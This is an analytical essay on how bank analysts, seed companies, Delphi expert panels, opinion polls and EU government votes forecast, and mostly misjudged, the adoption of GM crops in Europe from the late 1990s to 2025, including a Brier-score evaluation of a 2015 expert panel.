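Ramey thought GM crops were safe and good for the environment, but he had doubts about what buyers would pay for them. He expected food manufacturers to avoid GM ingredients because campaigners would threaten to boycott any brand that used them, and cheap tests would let buyers detect GM grain and refuse it. Conventional grain already sold at a premium. If the premium kept growing, it would exceed what farmers gained from GM seed, and they would earn more by planting conventional seed.

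Ramey also thought the timing was bad, because the world was "drowning in too much grain" and higher yields would only lower prices. He cut his rating on the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred to "sell" and advised clients to leave the seed sector. The market expected more than 57 million hectares (140 million acres) of GM crops worldwide in 2001, a figure he considered "clearly at risk".

Mitsch and Mitchell had been warning for nine months that the industry was "going the way of the nuclear industry". Their July note described three scenarios from an exercise at an industry gathering. In the first, everybody accepts GM crops, which become cheap commodities with thin profits. In the second, a minor event sets off a wave of new regulation. In the third, which gave the note its title, consumers decide they prefer conventional or organic food. All three were bad for shareholders. Unlike the Strategy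 Unit four years later, the analysts said which scenario was ahead. They wrote that consumer refusal was leading in Europe and could easily spread to the United States.

Deutsche Bank (1999) also noted that companies were hedging. DuPont was developing GM crops while advertising one of its own soybeans as non-GM, which the bank said helped create the non-GM premium that made GM crops less attractive.

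### Credit Suisse and the other analysts

In December 1999 Credit Suisse First Boston also compared GM crops to nuclear power. According to Ingham and Johnston (1999), writing in the Express, which was campaigning against GM food, the bank's analysts thought both technologies scientifically sound but added that "no one is building new nuclear plants today". They wrote that the progress of GM crops "no longer appears inevitable to us". The claim is modest, and the bank had little reason to exaggerate because its clients had included some of the largest biotechnology firms.

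The comparison fits European fields well but doesn't fit the Americas at all. European farmers kept planting the maize that the EU approved in 1998, and almost nothing new followed it.

Other analysts were more hopeful. Nick Redfield of Banc One told Multinational Monitor in early 2000 that GM planting would be flat that year, and that Brazil was six to nine months from approving GM soybeans. Alex Hittle of A.G. Edwards also expected little change that year. William Fiala of Edward Jones thought Europe had clearly gone GM-free, but that the only question elsewhere was how fast people would accept GM crops. Most of them expected the market to revive once companies sold crops with benefits for shoppers, such as healthier oils. Even Mitsch thought such crops were only three to five years away. Six years later, according to FoodNavigator's *A decade on*, Friends of the Earth could still say that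 only herbicide tolerance and insect resistance had reached the market on any scale.

### What companies told investors

Monsanto stayed publicly hopeful for some time. In October 1999 its head of investor relations said the European row over GM crops had had "very little impact" on results, according to Farmers Weekly's *Monsanto undaunted by GM row* (1999). The agricultural business had just reported a loss of $25 million, compared with a profit of $103 million a year earlier, though the cost of buying seed companies also contributed. In 2001 Monsanto's chief executive, Hendrik Verfaillie, saw "positive signs" that the approval processes in Europe and Brazil were moving, Just Food reported.

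Monsanto's 2002 slides for investors listed five products awaiting approval that, with the extra Roundup sales they would bring, could add $600 million a year to earnings. None of the five depended on planting in Europe. The only European item was permission to import Roundup Ready maize, which tolerates glyphosate. Monsanto would profit because American farmers would plant more of it once they could sell the grain to Europe.

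In August 2002, after a warning that profits would be a third lower than hoped, Verfaillie told the Financial Times that the company was "assuming no progress in Europe until 2005". His reason, quoted in a Guardian report carried by Dawn, was that "it is better to under-promise than under-deliver". Hagan, in *Monsanto's misery*, gave the date as 2005 at the earliest.

In July 2004 the EU approved one type of Roundup Ready maize for import as animal feed, but not for planting (Becker, *Europe Approves Genetically Modified Corn as Animal Feed*, New York Times). Verfaillie's assumed date of 2005 was therefore a few months too late for imports and far too early for planting, although he had given it only as the earliest date.

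In March 2002, a DuPont spokesman told Farmers Weekly it was "very doubtful" that the EU would accept GM in the next "five, 10 or even 15 years". He was explaining why DuPont had cancelled research on hybrid wheats it had meant to use for GM traits, according to GMWatch's *R.I.P. GM crops* (2002).

### Closing the programmes

The seed company Advanta abandoned its GM work in Europe at about the same time. It had run forty GM trial plots in 1996 but only one in its last season. It had applied for fifteen Dutch trial permits, and the first arrived after fourteen months, when the growing season had already started. Its spokesman, Kees Noome, saw "not a cent to be earned" from GM crops for five to ten years. Aventis had all the permits it needed to sell a GM fodder maize in the Netherlands but chose not to launch it. Bayer made much the same choice in Britain two years later.

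Monsanto took longer to retreat. The Independent reported in 1999 that the company might withdraw from Britain, but its managers told Chataway and Tait that they had no plans to leave Europe. By then investors were pressing the company to break up. Martinson (1999) reported that its shares had fallen from $51 in May to just over $38 in October, which analysts thought was a fair price for the company without its GM business.

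That December Monsanto agreed to merge with the drug maker Pharmacia & Upjohn, whose chief executive would run the combined company. Novartis and AstraZeneca were already combining their farm businesses into a separate company so that they would no longer own them. "I guess we naively thought" that the rest of the world would reach the same conclusion, Shapiro told Kilman and Burton (1999).

In 2003 Monsanto put its cereal stations in Cambridge, France, Germany and the Czech Republic up for sale, according to GMWatch's *GM crops giant Monsanto pulls out of Europe*. Monsanto had bought the Cambridge breeder five years earlier. BASF moved its European GM research to the United States in 2012.

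In July 2013 Monsanto told Reuters that it would withdraw its requests to grow five types of GM maize, a GM soybean and a GM sugar beet in the EU because it saw no commercial prospects for them there (Dunmore, 2013, *Monsanto to withdraw EU approval requests for new GMO crops*). The company would keep its application to renew approval of MON810 maize and continue seeking import approvals. Europe was then importing more than 30 million tonnes of mostly GM animal feed a year.

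ISAAA's *GM Maize Area in Spain Increases by 20%* (2013) quotes Monsanto's statement that the EU was "effectively a conventional seed market". Spanish farmers planted more MON810 that year than in any other, but sales in one region with corn borers could not cover the cost of seven applications that governments would not approve.

### How the forecasts turned out

The table shows the claims that had a date or a number.

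| Forecaster | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Monsanto, annual report for 1998 | 74 million hectares of GM crops worldwide by 2002 | 59 million |
| Ramey, Deutsche Bank, May 1999 | the expected 57 million hectares worldwide in 2001 is "at risk" | 52.6 million |
| Redfield, Banc One, early 2000 | Brazil approves GM soybeans in six to nine months | temporary permits for the 2004 harvest |
| DuPont spokesman, March 2002 | EU acceptance doubtful for 5, 10 or even 15 years | one starch potato, grown for two seasons, and no other new crop |
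| Noome, Advanta, about 2002 | nothing to earn from GM crops for 5 to 10 years | correct, except for insect-resistant maize |
| Verfaillie, Monsanto, August 2002 | no progress in Europe until 2005 | import approval in July 2004, no new maize to plant |
| Clive James, ISAAA, January 2006 | five EU countries planting, possibly the start of a trend | two countries from 2017 |

The figure for 2002 comes from Industrial Info Resources' *Biotech Crops Keep Growing as Consumer Doubts Persist* (2003). Monsanto's forecast of 74 million hectares was too high by about a quarter, possibly more. Monsanto started from 23 million hectares in 1998, while James (1998), in *Global Review of Commercialized Transgenic Crops*, counted 27.8 million, so the company may have been forecasting only crops that carried its own traits. In that case, its error was larger. The world reached 74 million hectares at least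 two years late.

Ramey was right that the market's figure for 2001 was too high, but only by about 8%. The world's GM area had nearly doubled since 1998, so GM crops were not dying out. By 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global, Brazil alone had 70 million hectares of GM crops, more than the whole world had in 2001. The world total was a record 216 million hectares, and China's area grew by 79% that year. In the long run, the bearish analysts were right about planting in Europe but wrong about nearly everywhere else.

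They wrongly expected shoppers' rejection of GM food to affect farmers through the price of grain. That could happen with soybeans sold to Japanese brewers or baby-food makers, who paid extra for non-GM supplies. But most maize and soybeans are fed to animals, and few buyers would pay a premium for non-GM feed. A Monsanto manager had told Chataway and Tait that retailers wanted GM-free feed but "won't pay a penny more". Redfield made a similar point about American grain. According to a Monsanto release carried by SeedQuest, the grain trader Cargill said in late 1999 that it would pay full price for GM soybeans and maize that the main import markets had approved.

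### Did money at stake make the forecasts better?

Monsanto had more money at stake than anyone, and its forecasts were among the worst. Its executives had spent billions on seed companies, which made it hard for them to say publicly that one of the markets would not open. Their research also took so long that public hostility in 1999 could not change it much. When asked whether public opinion and regulation would affect research, one manager said, "The simple answer is no".

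The analysts were risking their clients' money and their own reputations, but their advice on Monsanto only had to hold for a few months. Anyone who sold the shares in May 1999 did well by October. That success depended on other investors losing confidence, which Deutsche Bank's advice probably encouraged, and the sale would have done just as well if European farmers had begun planting GM crops in 2004. It is therefore weak evidence that the analysts could forecast what farmers would do.

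Pessimistic forecasts are also easier to find today than optimistic ones. Vidal mentions that analysts were calling Monsanto primed for success until the spring of 1999, but nobody reposts those notes. Campaigners kept the Deutsche Bank reports in circulation. The agricultural economist Charles Benbrook got permission to put one online, and his *Request for Deutsche Bank Biotech Report* reports over 4,000 downloads, nearly 1,000 of them by people in the agrochemical industry. *Biotechnology companies face new foe* (Lambrecht, 1999) treated this as a new kind of problem for the companies. The DuPont quotation is preserved on a campaign website under the heading "R.I.P. GM crops".

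Multinational Monitor's round-up is a fairer sample, because its reporter chose the analysts before anyone knew the outcome. None of the four predicted that Europe would soon accept GM crops. Redfield and Fiala, who thought the industry would win in the end, forecast the United States better than Mitsch, who feared American shoppers would follow Europeans in rejecting GM food. Four analysts are too few to prove much, but they seem to have forecast Europe well. Deutsche Bank's forecast is remembered partly because of its title.

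The companies' decisions to cancel projects were more informative than most of what their executives said. A spokesman may blame public opinion for a project that was failing anyway. By 2002 the moratorium was also four years old, so pessimism took less foresight than it had in 1998. The consultants at PG Economics had the same four years of evidence, but in February 2003 they still told clients to expect herbicide-tolerant wheat on European farms by 2013. Eleven months earlier, the farming trade press had reported that DuPont had stopped the wheat research it needed to sell GM traits in Europe.

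## Two expert panels: the Delphi surveys of the 1990s and 2015

Bank analysts and seed companies mostly formed their views of Europe on their own, whereas a Delphi survey polls a group of experts in rounds, letting each see the group's answers and revise their own. The EU paid for two such surveys relevant to GM crops. In the late 1990s, a team led by Klaus Menrad questioned more than 1,750 experts in five countries about biotechnology in farming and food. In late 2015, researchers at the University of Reading asked a panel of 26 experts how likely European farmers were to get each of 17 GM crops before 2025. The panel gave mostly low ratings, and none of the 17 crops arrived.

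### How a Delphi survey works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s, according to the paper on the Reading survey, *Identifying GM crops for future cultivation in the EU* (McFarlane, Jones and colleagues, 2018). The organisers write questions, usually as short statements about a future development, and send them to experts in the field, who each answer alone. The organisers then send a summary of the answers back to the same experts, who can keep or change their first answers. Some organisers stop there, while others run more rounds until the answers hardly change.

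The experts don't learn who gave which answer, so a famous or forceful member has less chance to dominate the group. Fraunhofer ISI's *Delphi98 Ergebnisse* (1998) points out that anonymity also lets people change their minds without losing face. It reports on a German survey of science and technology, which Menrad's institute ran at about the same time as the five-country survey. More than 100 specialists helped write its 1,070 statements. The organisers approached over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,400 took part and almost 1,900 finished both rounds. They counted people as experts even if they only followed the literature, partly to offset specialists who held extreme opinions.

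A Delphi survey can only pool what its participants already believe. If they share a mistake, seeing each other's answers will probably make them more confident in it. The German organisers asked in their introduction whether all the researchers could be wrong together.

### The five-country survey

Menrad worked at the Fraunhofer Institute in Karlsruhe and later helped the Joint Research Centre with its 2003 study of coming GM crops. For the Delphi survey he joined researchers in Greece, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy. *Future Impacts of Biotechnology on Agriculture, Food Production and Food Processing*, a 1999 book by Menrad, Agrafiotis and colleagues, gives the full results. The team meant the panel to include farmers, consumers and opponents of biotechnology as well as companies and research institutes.

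The questionnaire contained 71 statements about the future. More than 1,750 experts answered the first round and 1,200 the second, according to CORDIS's *Future impacts of biotechnology on agriculture, food production and food processing*. A record of the survey's executive summary, Fraunhofer ISI's *Future impacts of biotechnology on agriculture, food production and food processing* (1998), gives a figure of more than 7,000 experts, which is probably the number invited. If so, about one in four replied.

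The experts expected the food industry to use biotechnology fairly broadly by the end of the next decade, or about 2010. The examples in the CORDIS summary are all from food processing. Food makers would use enzymes from genetically engineered microbes on a large scale, and brewers would make beer with engineered yeast. The summary gives no date or area for any GM crop, including maize in Germany or Italy.

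The enzyme forecast probably did much better than any forecast of planting. At the time of the survey, cheese makers were already using chymosin, the enzyme that curdles milk, from engineered microbes, and such enzymes are now routine in food processing. Manufacturers grow the microbes in closed tanks, so they don't need approval to release a GM organism into the environment. EU labelling rules also exempt enzymes that serve only as processing aids, so shoppers see no GM label on the cheese. The yeast forecast seems to have failed, since engineered yeast has not become common in European brewing.

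Summaries that covered farming and food together could therefore be right about one and wrong about the other. *Future impacts of biotechnology on agriculture and food processing* (1999), a journal article on the survey, predicted that the EU's "agro-food sector" would use significantly more biotechnology products and methods within ten years. The executive summary of September 1998 was more cautious. It reported that the experts in all five countries thought development would take a very long time, and that food would lag behind medicine. The ten-year forecast turned out to be good news for enzyme makers but not for seed companies.

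The experts in Spain, Italy and Greece were more optimistic than those in Germany and the Netherlands. This difference only partly predicted which countries would plant GM crops. Spain became Europe's main grower of GM maize, but Italy and Greece kept the crop out, and Italy's field trials almost disappeared. Germany, where the experts were the most critical, allowed GM maize for a few years before banning it in 2009.

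### The split among German experts

The researchers divided the German experts into five groups. Industry and research institutes were at one extreme, and consumers and critics were at the other. Farmers were in between but clearly closer to the consumers and critics, which should have worried anyone forecasting seed sales, since farmers would have to buy the seed.

The groups disagreed most about engineered enzymes in food processing, the application that has probably succeeded best. According to CORDIS, industry and research experts tended to approve of the enzymes, while most farmers, consumers and critics were sceptical or rejected them. These opinions do not show whether each group expected the enzymes to spread, since critics could dislike them and still expect food companies to use them.

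The broader German survey came closer to a forecast for GM food. GM soybeans had just reached Germany when the experts answered, and retailers were already pressing food makers not to use GM ingredients. The experts thought this pressure might matter for a few years but would pass. As many as 95% thought food made wholly or partly with genetic engineering could take a stated share of German food sales in the coming decades, but only if companies or governments fully informed consumers and met their wish for labels, and nobody had bad experiences with the products.

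The EU did require labels for GM food and tightened the rules in 2003, but food companies responded by avoiding ingredients that would need a label. Retailers' resistance has lasted more than 25 years. The experts knew that most consumers rejected GM food, and Fraunhofer ISI reports that this was one of the main social problems they expected. They seem to have thought that information would overcome the rejection, as Monsanto's chief executive also hoped in 1999.

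### The Reading panel of 2015

The Reading researchers, funded by the EU through a project called AMIGA, emailed 212 experts. They found these experts among speakers and participants at GM crop conferences, people who had published in the journal AgBioForum or been cited there, and their own contacts. About two thirds of those invited were in Europe and a quarter in North America. After a reminder, 51 replied, and 26 gave answers complete enough to keep.

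This left a panel of ten academics, nine people from companies, four from research institutes and three government officials. People from companies made up 17% of those invited but 35% of the panel, because they were more than twice as likely as academics to send back a usable answer. The researchers listed no consumers or campaigners on the panel.

McFarlane and colleagues asked which crops would become commercially available in the EU over ten years, "should the policy environment become permissive enough to allow their cultivation". The panel members rated 17 combinations of crop and trait from 0 ("not likely") to 5 ("very likely"). Ten of the traits were meant to help the farmer, and seven would change the harvested product, for example by adding omega-3 oils to rape. About 60 days after the first mailing, each member saw their own ratings beside the panel's average and could change them,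 and seven of the 26 did.

The table lists the average ratings, highest first. The probability is the second-round rating divided by 5, and the squared error, used in the score below, is the square of that probability.

| Crop and trait | First round | Second round | Probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, herbicide-tolerant and insect-resistant | 2.72 | 2.76 | 55% | 0.305 |
| Soybeans, herbicide-tolerant | 2.40 | 2.48 | 50% | 0.246 |
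| Sugar beet, herbicide-tolerant | 2.39 | 2.39 | 48% | 0.228 |
| Potatoes, disease-resistant | 2.23 | 2.27 | 45% | 0.206 |
| Winter oilseed rape, herbicide-tolerant | 2.17 | 2.17 | 43% | 0.188 |
| Oilseed rape with omega-3 oils | 2.08 | 2.13 | 43% | 0.181 |
| Oilseed rape with less saturated fat | 2.08 | 2.08 | 42% | 0.173 |
| Maize, drought-tolerant | 2.13 | 2.04 | 41% | 0.166 |
| Soybeans, more nutritious | 1.75 | 1.75 | 35% | 0.123 |
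| Potatoes, bruise-resistant | 1.70 | 1.65 | 33% | 0.109 |
| Potatoes, insect-resistant | 1.38 | 1.33 | 27% | 0.071 |
| Wheat, drought-tolerant | 1.39 | 1.30 | 26% | 0.068 |
| Wheat, better for bread | 1.17 | 1.26 | 25% | 0.064 |
| Wheat with more fibre | 1.13 | 1.08 | 22% | 0.047 |
| Wheat with less of the protein linked to coeliac disease | 1.13 | 1.04 | 21% | 0.043 |
| Wheat, frost-tolerant | 0.91 | 0.78 | 16% | 0.024 |
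| Barley, frost-tolerant | 0.87 | 0.74 | 15% | 0.022 |

Farmers outside Europe were already growing the crops at the top of the list. The panel expected the maize to raise yields by about 6% and cut farmers' costs by about 5%. NCFAP had assumed a much larger yield gain, 15%, for insect-resistant maize in 2003. The panel was less convincing on seed prices. In theory, seed should cost more when the harvest sells for a higher price, but the researchers found almost no sign of this in the panel's estimates for crops with improved food quality.

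None of the 17 crops reached European farmers by the deadline. Guerrero confirms that in 2025 MON810 was still the only GM crop approved for planting. MON810 is a maize, but it doesn't count as the one on the panel's list because it is not herbicide-tolerant. Imports continued. The European Commission's *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops* (2025) covers two maize products, a soybean and an oilseed rape, which companies may import for food and feed but farmers may not plant.

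### What "most likely" meant

Many readers see only the paper's abstract, which lists herbicide-tolerant and insect-resistant maize, sugar beet and soybeans as the crops with farming traits "most likely to become available in the EU before 2025". The abstract omits the ratings. The panel rated the maize the most likely on the list, but barely above the middle of the scale, and rated the sugar beet and soybeans below the middle. Among the crops with improved food quality, the abstract highlights rape with less saturated fat, although the panel rated rape with omega-3 oils slightly higher.

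In the body of the paper, which is clearer, McFarlane and colleagues read a rating of 2.5 as a likelihood of about 50% and wrote that the panel had only modest expectations that any GM crop would become available. They suggested three possible reasons: some of the crops were still in early development, the panel expected EU policy to stay difficult, and the outlook was too uncertain for the members to reach a consensus. Yet they concluded that the study had "confirmed, and to some extent quantified, the likelihood of forthcoming benefits", which sounds more optimistic than the ratings in the table.

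### Scoring the panel

The Brier score measures how close a set of probabilities came to what happened. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each event, the scorer takes the probability given, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

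Here N is the number of events, pᵢ the probability of event i, and oᵢ its outcome, 1 or 0. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is certain and wrong every time. All 17 outcomes are 0, so the panel's score is the average of the squared probabilities. For the maize, 2.76 divided by 5 is 0.552, and its square is 0.305. The 17 squares add up to 2.264, so the score is 0.133.

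| Forecast for the 17 crops | Brier score |
|---|---|
| "No" for every crop | 0 |
| 5% for every crop | 0.0025 |
| 34% for every crop (the panel's average) | 0.118 |
| The panel, second round | 0.133 |
| The panel, first round | 0.134 |
| The panel, if 0 means 10% and 5 means 90% | 0.150 |
| 50% for every crop | 0.25 |

The panel did clearly better than someone who answered 50% throughout, but much worse than someone who always said "no". A low forecast didn't require hindsight in 2015, because European farmers had planted only one of the 20 crops on the Joint Research Centre's list for 2008 to 2012. Someone who used that 5% rate as their forecast would have scored almost perfectly.

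The second round improved the score by only 0.001. The members lowered their average for eight crops and raised it for five. The five included the maize and the soybeans, two of the three crops they rated highest, so the feedback made those two forecasts slightly worse. The researchers took the small changes between rounds to mean that the members already largely agreed. But the paper gives only the change in the spread of answers, not the spread itself. An average of 2.5 could come from 26 people who were all unsure, or from half the panel answering 0 and half answering 5. The researchers also suggest that the panel was too uncertain to reach a consensus, which fits poorly with their claim that it had converged.

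There is good reason to doubt that the ratings were probabilities. Members who chose "very likely" or "not likely" need not have meant 100% or 0%. If the ends of the scale stood for 90% and 10%, the score would worsen to 0.150. A member who ticked 2 or 3 may have meant "I don't know".

A bigger doubt comes from the wording of the question, which assumed that policy would become permissive. Taken literally, the ratings forecast what would happen under a permissive policy, and because the EU never adopted one, the outcome cannot show whether they were wrong. But American farmers had been growing herbicide-tolerant soybeans since 1996, so a panel that assumed European permission should have rated them close to 5, and this panel rated them 2.48. The members probably did not make that assumption and lowered their ratings because they doubted that permission would come. Some declined to suggest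 further GM crops for the same reason.

On this reading, the panel was more hopeful than the word "low" suggests. If soybeans were ready to sell and only politics stood in the way, a rating of 2.48 meant about a 50% chance of the EU opening up. The panel gave the maize a 55% chance, which implies at least a 55% chance that one or more of the 17 crops would arrive. The 17 probabilities add up to 5.85, so the panel in effect expected about six of the crops to arrive. By contrast, the paper's introduction cites a British parliamentary committee that saw only a "slight prospect" of the EU approving more GM crops for planting.

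The same governments decided on all 17 crops, so the forecasts were not 17 separate tests either. If those governments had changed course, several crops might have arrived together, and the panel would have looked accurate. The score also does not measure whether the panel ranked the crops correctly. Herbicide-tolerant maize may have been closer to being grown in Europe than frost-tolerant barley, but since neither arrived, the panel would have scored better by giving every crop the same 34%.

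### What had changed since the 1990s

Both teams used much the same method, two rounds of anonymous questionnaires. The Reading forecasts are easier to check against what happened because the questions named the crops and set a date, whereas the published summaries of the earlier survey refer to broad use across farming and food.

The Reading panel was still doubtful, although its membership was very different from the earlier panel's and should have made it more optimistic. Menrad's team had wanted consumers and opponents on its panel, while the Reading panel came from universities, companies, research institutes and government. In the German results of the 1990s, industry and research experts were the most in favour of biotechnology. With only 26 members on the Reading panel, a few enthusiasts from seed companies could also have moved the averages noticeably.

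The most likely explanation is therefore the evidence that had built up between the two surveys. When Menrad's executive summary appeared in September 1998, the EU had just approved MON810 and had not yet stopped approving GM products. The Reading panel answered in the second half of 2015, after Monsanto and BASF had given up on planting in Europe and while 19 governments were using the new opt-out against MON810. Attention had also moved towards policy. Between 2006 and 2008, EPTA's *Genetically modified plants and food*, a project of Europe's parliamentary technology assessment offices, asked 183 experts about the challenges to European GM policy, and 71 answered.

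The comparison is inconclusive because the two panels answered different questions. An expert in 1998 could have correctly expected engineered enzymes in cheese and still had the same doubts about GM wheat as the Reading panel. But the Reading panel was only about half as doubtful as the record since 1998 justified.

Some of its members looked for a way around the politics and named gene-edited plants, rather than further GM crops, as more likely to reach farmers in the near future. The EU's lighter rules for such plants do not apply until July 2028.

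## Polls, retailers and government votes: what could be seen in 2003

The Reading panel answered in 2015, after seventeen years in which the EU had approved only one new GM crop for planting. Forecasters in 2003 had a shorter record, but they could already read opinion polls, supermarkets' buying policies and governments' statements about how they would vote. Most of this evidence suggested the market would stay closed.

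### What the polls asked

Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion poll, is based on interviews with about 1,000 people in each member state. Between 1991 and 2010 it included seven surveys on biotechnology. Interviewers asked whether biotechnology would improve people's way of life over the next 20 years, make it worse or have no effect. They also described GM food and asked whether it should be encouraged, with four possible answers from full agreement to full disagreement.

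The wording of the survey question on GM food changed over the years, so small changes in support may reflect the new wording rather than a change in opinion. In 1999 interviewers described GM food as higher in protein, longer-lasting or different in taste, according to *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (2000) by George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics who led the team that analysed the surveys. By 2005 the examples were plants altered to resist disease, give better food or grow faster, according to *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006).

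The table combines these two reports with the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) and the Commission's announcement of the 2002 results. The "decided public" means people who answered four questions about GM food with one of three common combinations of answers. They made up about half the sample in 2005.

| Year | Sample | Optimistic about biotechnology | Pessimistic | Decided public in favour of GM food | All respondents in favour of GM food |
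|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | about 16,000 in 15 countries | – | – | 61% | – |
| 1999 | 16,082 in 15 countries | 41% | 23% | 47% | – |
| 2002 | 16,500 in 15 countries | 44% | 17% | – | – |
| 2005 | 25,000 in 25 countries | 52% | 12% | 42% | 27% |
| 2010 | 30,800 in 32 countries | 53% | 20% | – | 23% |

The percentages for 2005 and 2010 cover only EU members. The 2010 report's text gives support for GM food that year as 27%, but its chart shows 23% in favour and 61% against. The 27% matches the 2005 survey.

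Between 1999 and 2005, optimism about biotechnology rose while support for GM food fell, although that support partly recovered in many countries in 2002. The next table shows support for GM food by country, as a percentage of those who expressed an opinion.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 | Commercial GM planting by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 | yes, the main grower |
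| Finland | 65 | 57 | 56 | 38 | 30 | none |
| Portugal | 63 | 47 | 56 | 56 | 37 | yes, from 2005 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 | none |
| Italy | 51 | 42 | 35 | 42 | 24 | none |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 | none |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 | until the 2009 ban |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 | until the 2008 ban |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 | none |

Public support alone did not lead to planting. Public opinion in Finland was about as favourable as in Spain until 2002, but Finnish farmers had no use for a maize that kills corn borers. In Romania, where farmers were growing GM maize in 2010, only 16% of people with an opinion supported GM food.

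### The thaw of 2002

In March 2003 the Commission published the 2002 survey together with the Joint Research Centre's list of coming crops. The joint press release, carried by Times Higher Education, reported that 44% of Europeans expected biotechnology to improve their lives, 17% did not and 25% were undecided. Optimism had fallen from 50% in 1991 to 41% in 1999, so the Commission presented the result as a reversal. Most of the improvement came from a drop in the share of pessimists, from 23% in 1999 to 17% in 2002.

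Supporters of GM crops welcomed the survey. William Rolleston, chairman of New Zealand's Life Sciences Network, saw a large potential market for suitably labelled GM products, according to Scoop's *Research shows Euros more optimistic about biotech*. He argued that shoppers often buy things they tell pollsters they would refuse, and pointed out that a GM tomato purée had outsold other brands in Europe. The survey report had also suggested that people were answering as citizens, not as consumers, because shops sold almost no GM food. That was a good reason to be careful about forecasting grocery sales from the survey, but ministers voting on GM crops had to answer to citizens.

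In *Climate change for biotechnology?*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2003) found less opposition in Britain after 1999 and thought the public "still open to persuasion". They were partly right, since British support for GM food fell again by 2005 but was the highest in the EU in 2010. That support made no difference to British farmers, who still had no approved crop that suited them.

The thaw was real for biotechnology as a whole. To compare years, the survey team used an index that leaves out people without an opinion:

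Index = 100 × (optimists − pessimists) / (optimists + pessimists + those expecting no effect)

For 2005 this gives 100 × (52 − 12) / (52 + 12 + 13), or about 52. The 2002 figures give 36. But the index could rise while support for GM food fell, as in Italy between 1999 and 2002, when the index doubled from 21 to 43 and support for GM food dropped from 42% to 35%. Gaskell and colleagues suggested that worries about GM crops had dominated opinion in the 1990s and that hopes for new medicines took over afterwards. The 44% therefore probably reflected opinions about medicine and was not good news for seed companies.

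The press release stated that most Europeans saw little value in GM food and thought it dangerous. Only Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Finland supported it overall. GM crops had wider support, with the public in favour in eight countries and opposed in France, Italy, Greece, Denmark, Austria and Luxembourg. Five of those six governments had already promised to block new approvals, and Austria had banned crops that the EU had approved.

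### Supermarkets withdraw

British shoppers bought GM food before it became controversial. Two supermarket chains sold GM tomato purée from 1995 to 1997 "without incident", according to an article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Then a small British chain, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its products. Gaskell reports that its larger rivals followed, mainly to protect their competitive position and not because they thought the food unsafe. Shoppers in his focus groups took the withdrawals as confirmation of their fears, saying "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us."

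Levidow (2009), in *Making Europe Unsafe for Agbiotech*, explains why the policy spread across Europe. Supermarkets had built up their own brands as a sign of quality, so a complaint about an ingredient damaged the shop's name. They also had no agreed definition of "GM" and were competing to sell food as non-GM under different criteria. By 1999 the European chains had excluded GM grain from their own-brand products, because otherwise they would have had to label them as GM. Food makers then changed suppliers, and farmers could no longer be sure that anyone would buy a GM harvest. This is partly why French farmers planted little of the Bt maize they were expected to adopt.

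Spanish farmers could sell GM maize because feed makers, who were short of American maize, bought it at the same price as conventional maize and mixed the two. Forecasters could see this exception in 2003 too. It was a reason to expect moderate growth in GM feed maize in Spain, but not to expect GM wheat, which millers would have had to sell to bakers as flour.

### The declarations of June 1999

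On 24 and 25 June 1999 the EU's environment ministers met to revise the law on releasing GM organisms. France wanted a formal moratorium, but Britain opposed this as illegal. Instead, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg signed a statement, which the Danish parliament's EU information service reproduces in *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999). They wanted the Commission to propose full rules on labelling and tracing "without delay", and said they needed to restore public and market confidence. BioWorld reported that they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until those rules were in place.

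A second group asked for stricter rules without making the same promise. BioWorld lists Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, while edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations* leaves out Spain. On BioWorld's list, only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither statement.

A forecaster could have worked out that the five governments had enough votes to carry out their threat. Until 2004 the 15 member states had 87 votes in the Council, and a proposal needed 62 to pass, so 26 votes were enough to block it. France and Italy had 10 votes each, Greece 5, Denmark 3 and Luxembourg 2, a total of 30. Austria's 4 brought the total for the six countries with hostile publics to 34. Abstentions also counted against a proposal, because it needed 62 votes in favour however many states voted.

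The Independent reported at the time that the five would form a blocking minority. A Commission spokesman told the paper that "there isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products."

A blocking minority could not legally stop an application, because the decision then returned to the Commission. In January 1997 the Commission had used that power to approve the insect-resistant maize Bt176, although France was the only member state in favour, according to Levidow. Consumer groups protested, and the European Parliament denounced the decision that April. After that, the Commission had good reason not to overrule most of Europe's governments on another crop for planting.

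But in 2003 there was good reason to expect approvals to resume. The five governments had made their promise conditional on new rules for labelling and tracing, and the EU adopted those rules that September. Forecasters who took the governments at their word would have been right about import approvals.

But some governments had objections that labelling the final product could not address. Levidow describes several that predate the declarations. Austria was promoting organic farming as the future of its small farms, Denmark was trying to keep weedkillers out of its groundwater, and Italy wanted to protect local specialities and their small producers. Any crop designed for large farms with heavy spraying would have conflicted with these policies.

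The national bans were a similar warning sign. In December 1999 Reuters reported that Austria, Luxembourg and France had restricted GM crops that the EU had approved. The EU's top scientific committee had found no new evidence to justify Austria's ban, yet the Commission was unlikely to sue any of the three countries soon. If the Commission would not enforce existing approvals, a new one was worth less to a seed company than the legal text implied.

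### The votes after 2004

The approvals resumed without the governments reaching agreement. In April 2004 agriculture ministers voted on whether to allow imports of a GM sweet maize. Six countries voted in favour, six voted against and three abstained. The Commission approved the maize the following month.

In June 2005 the Commission asked the environment ministers to lift several national bans, and they refused (Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the European Union, *Environment Council*, 2005). In March 2009 the Commission tried again with the Austrian and Hungarian bans on MON810, and 22 of the 27 governments voted to keep them.

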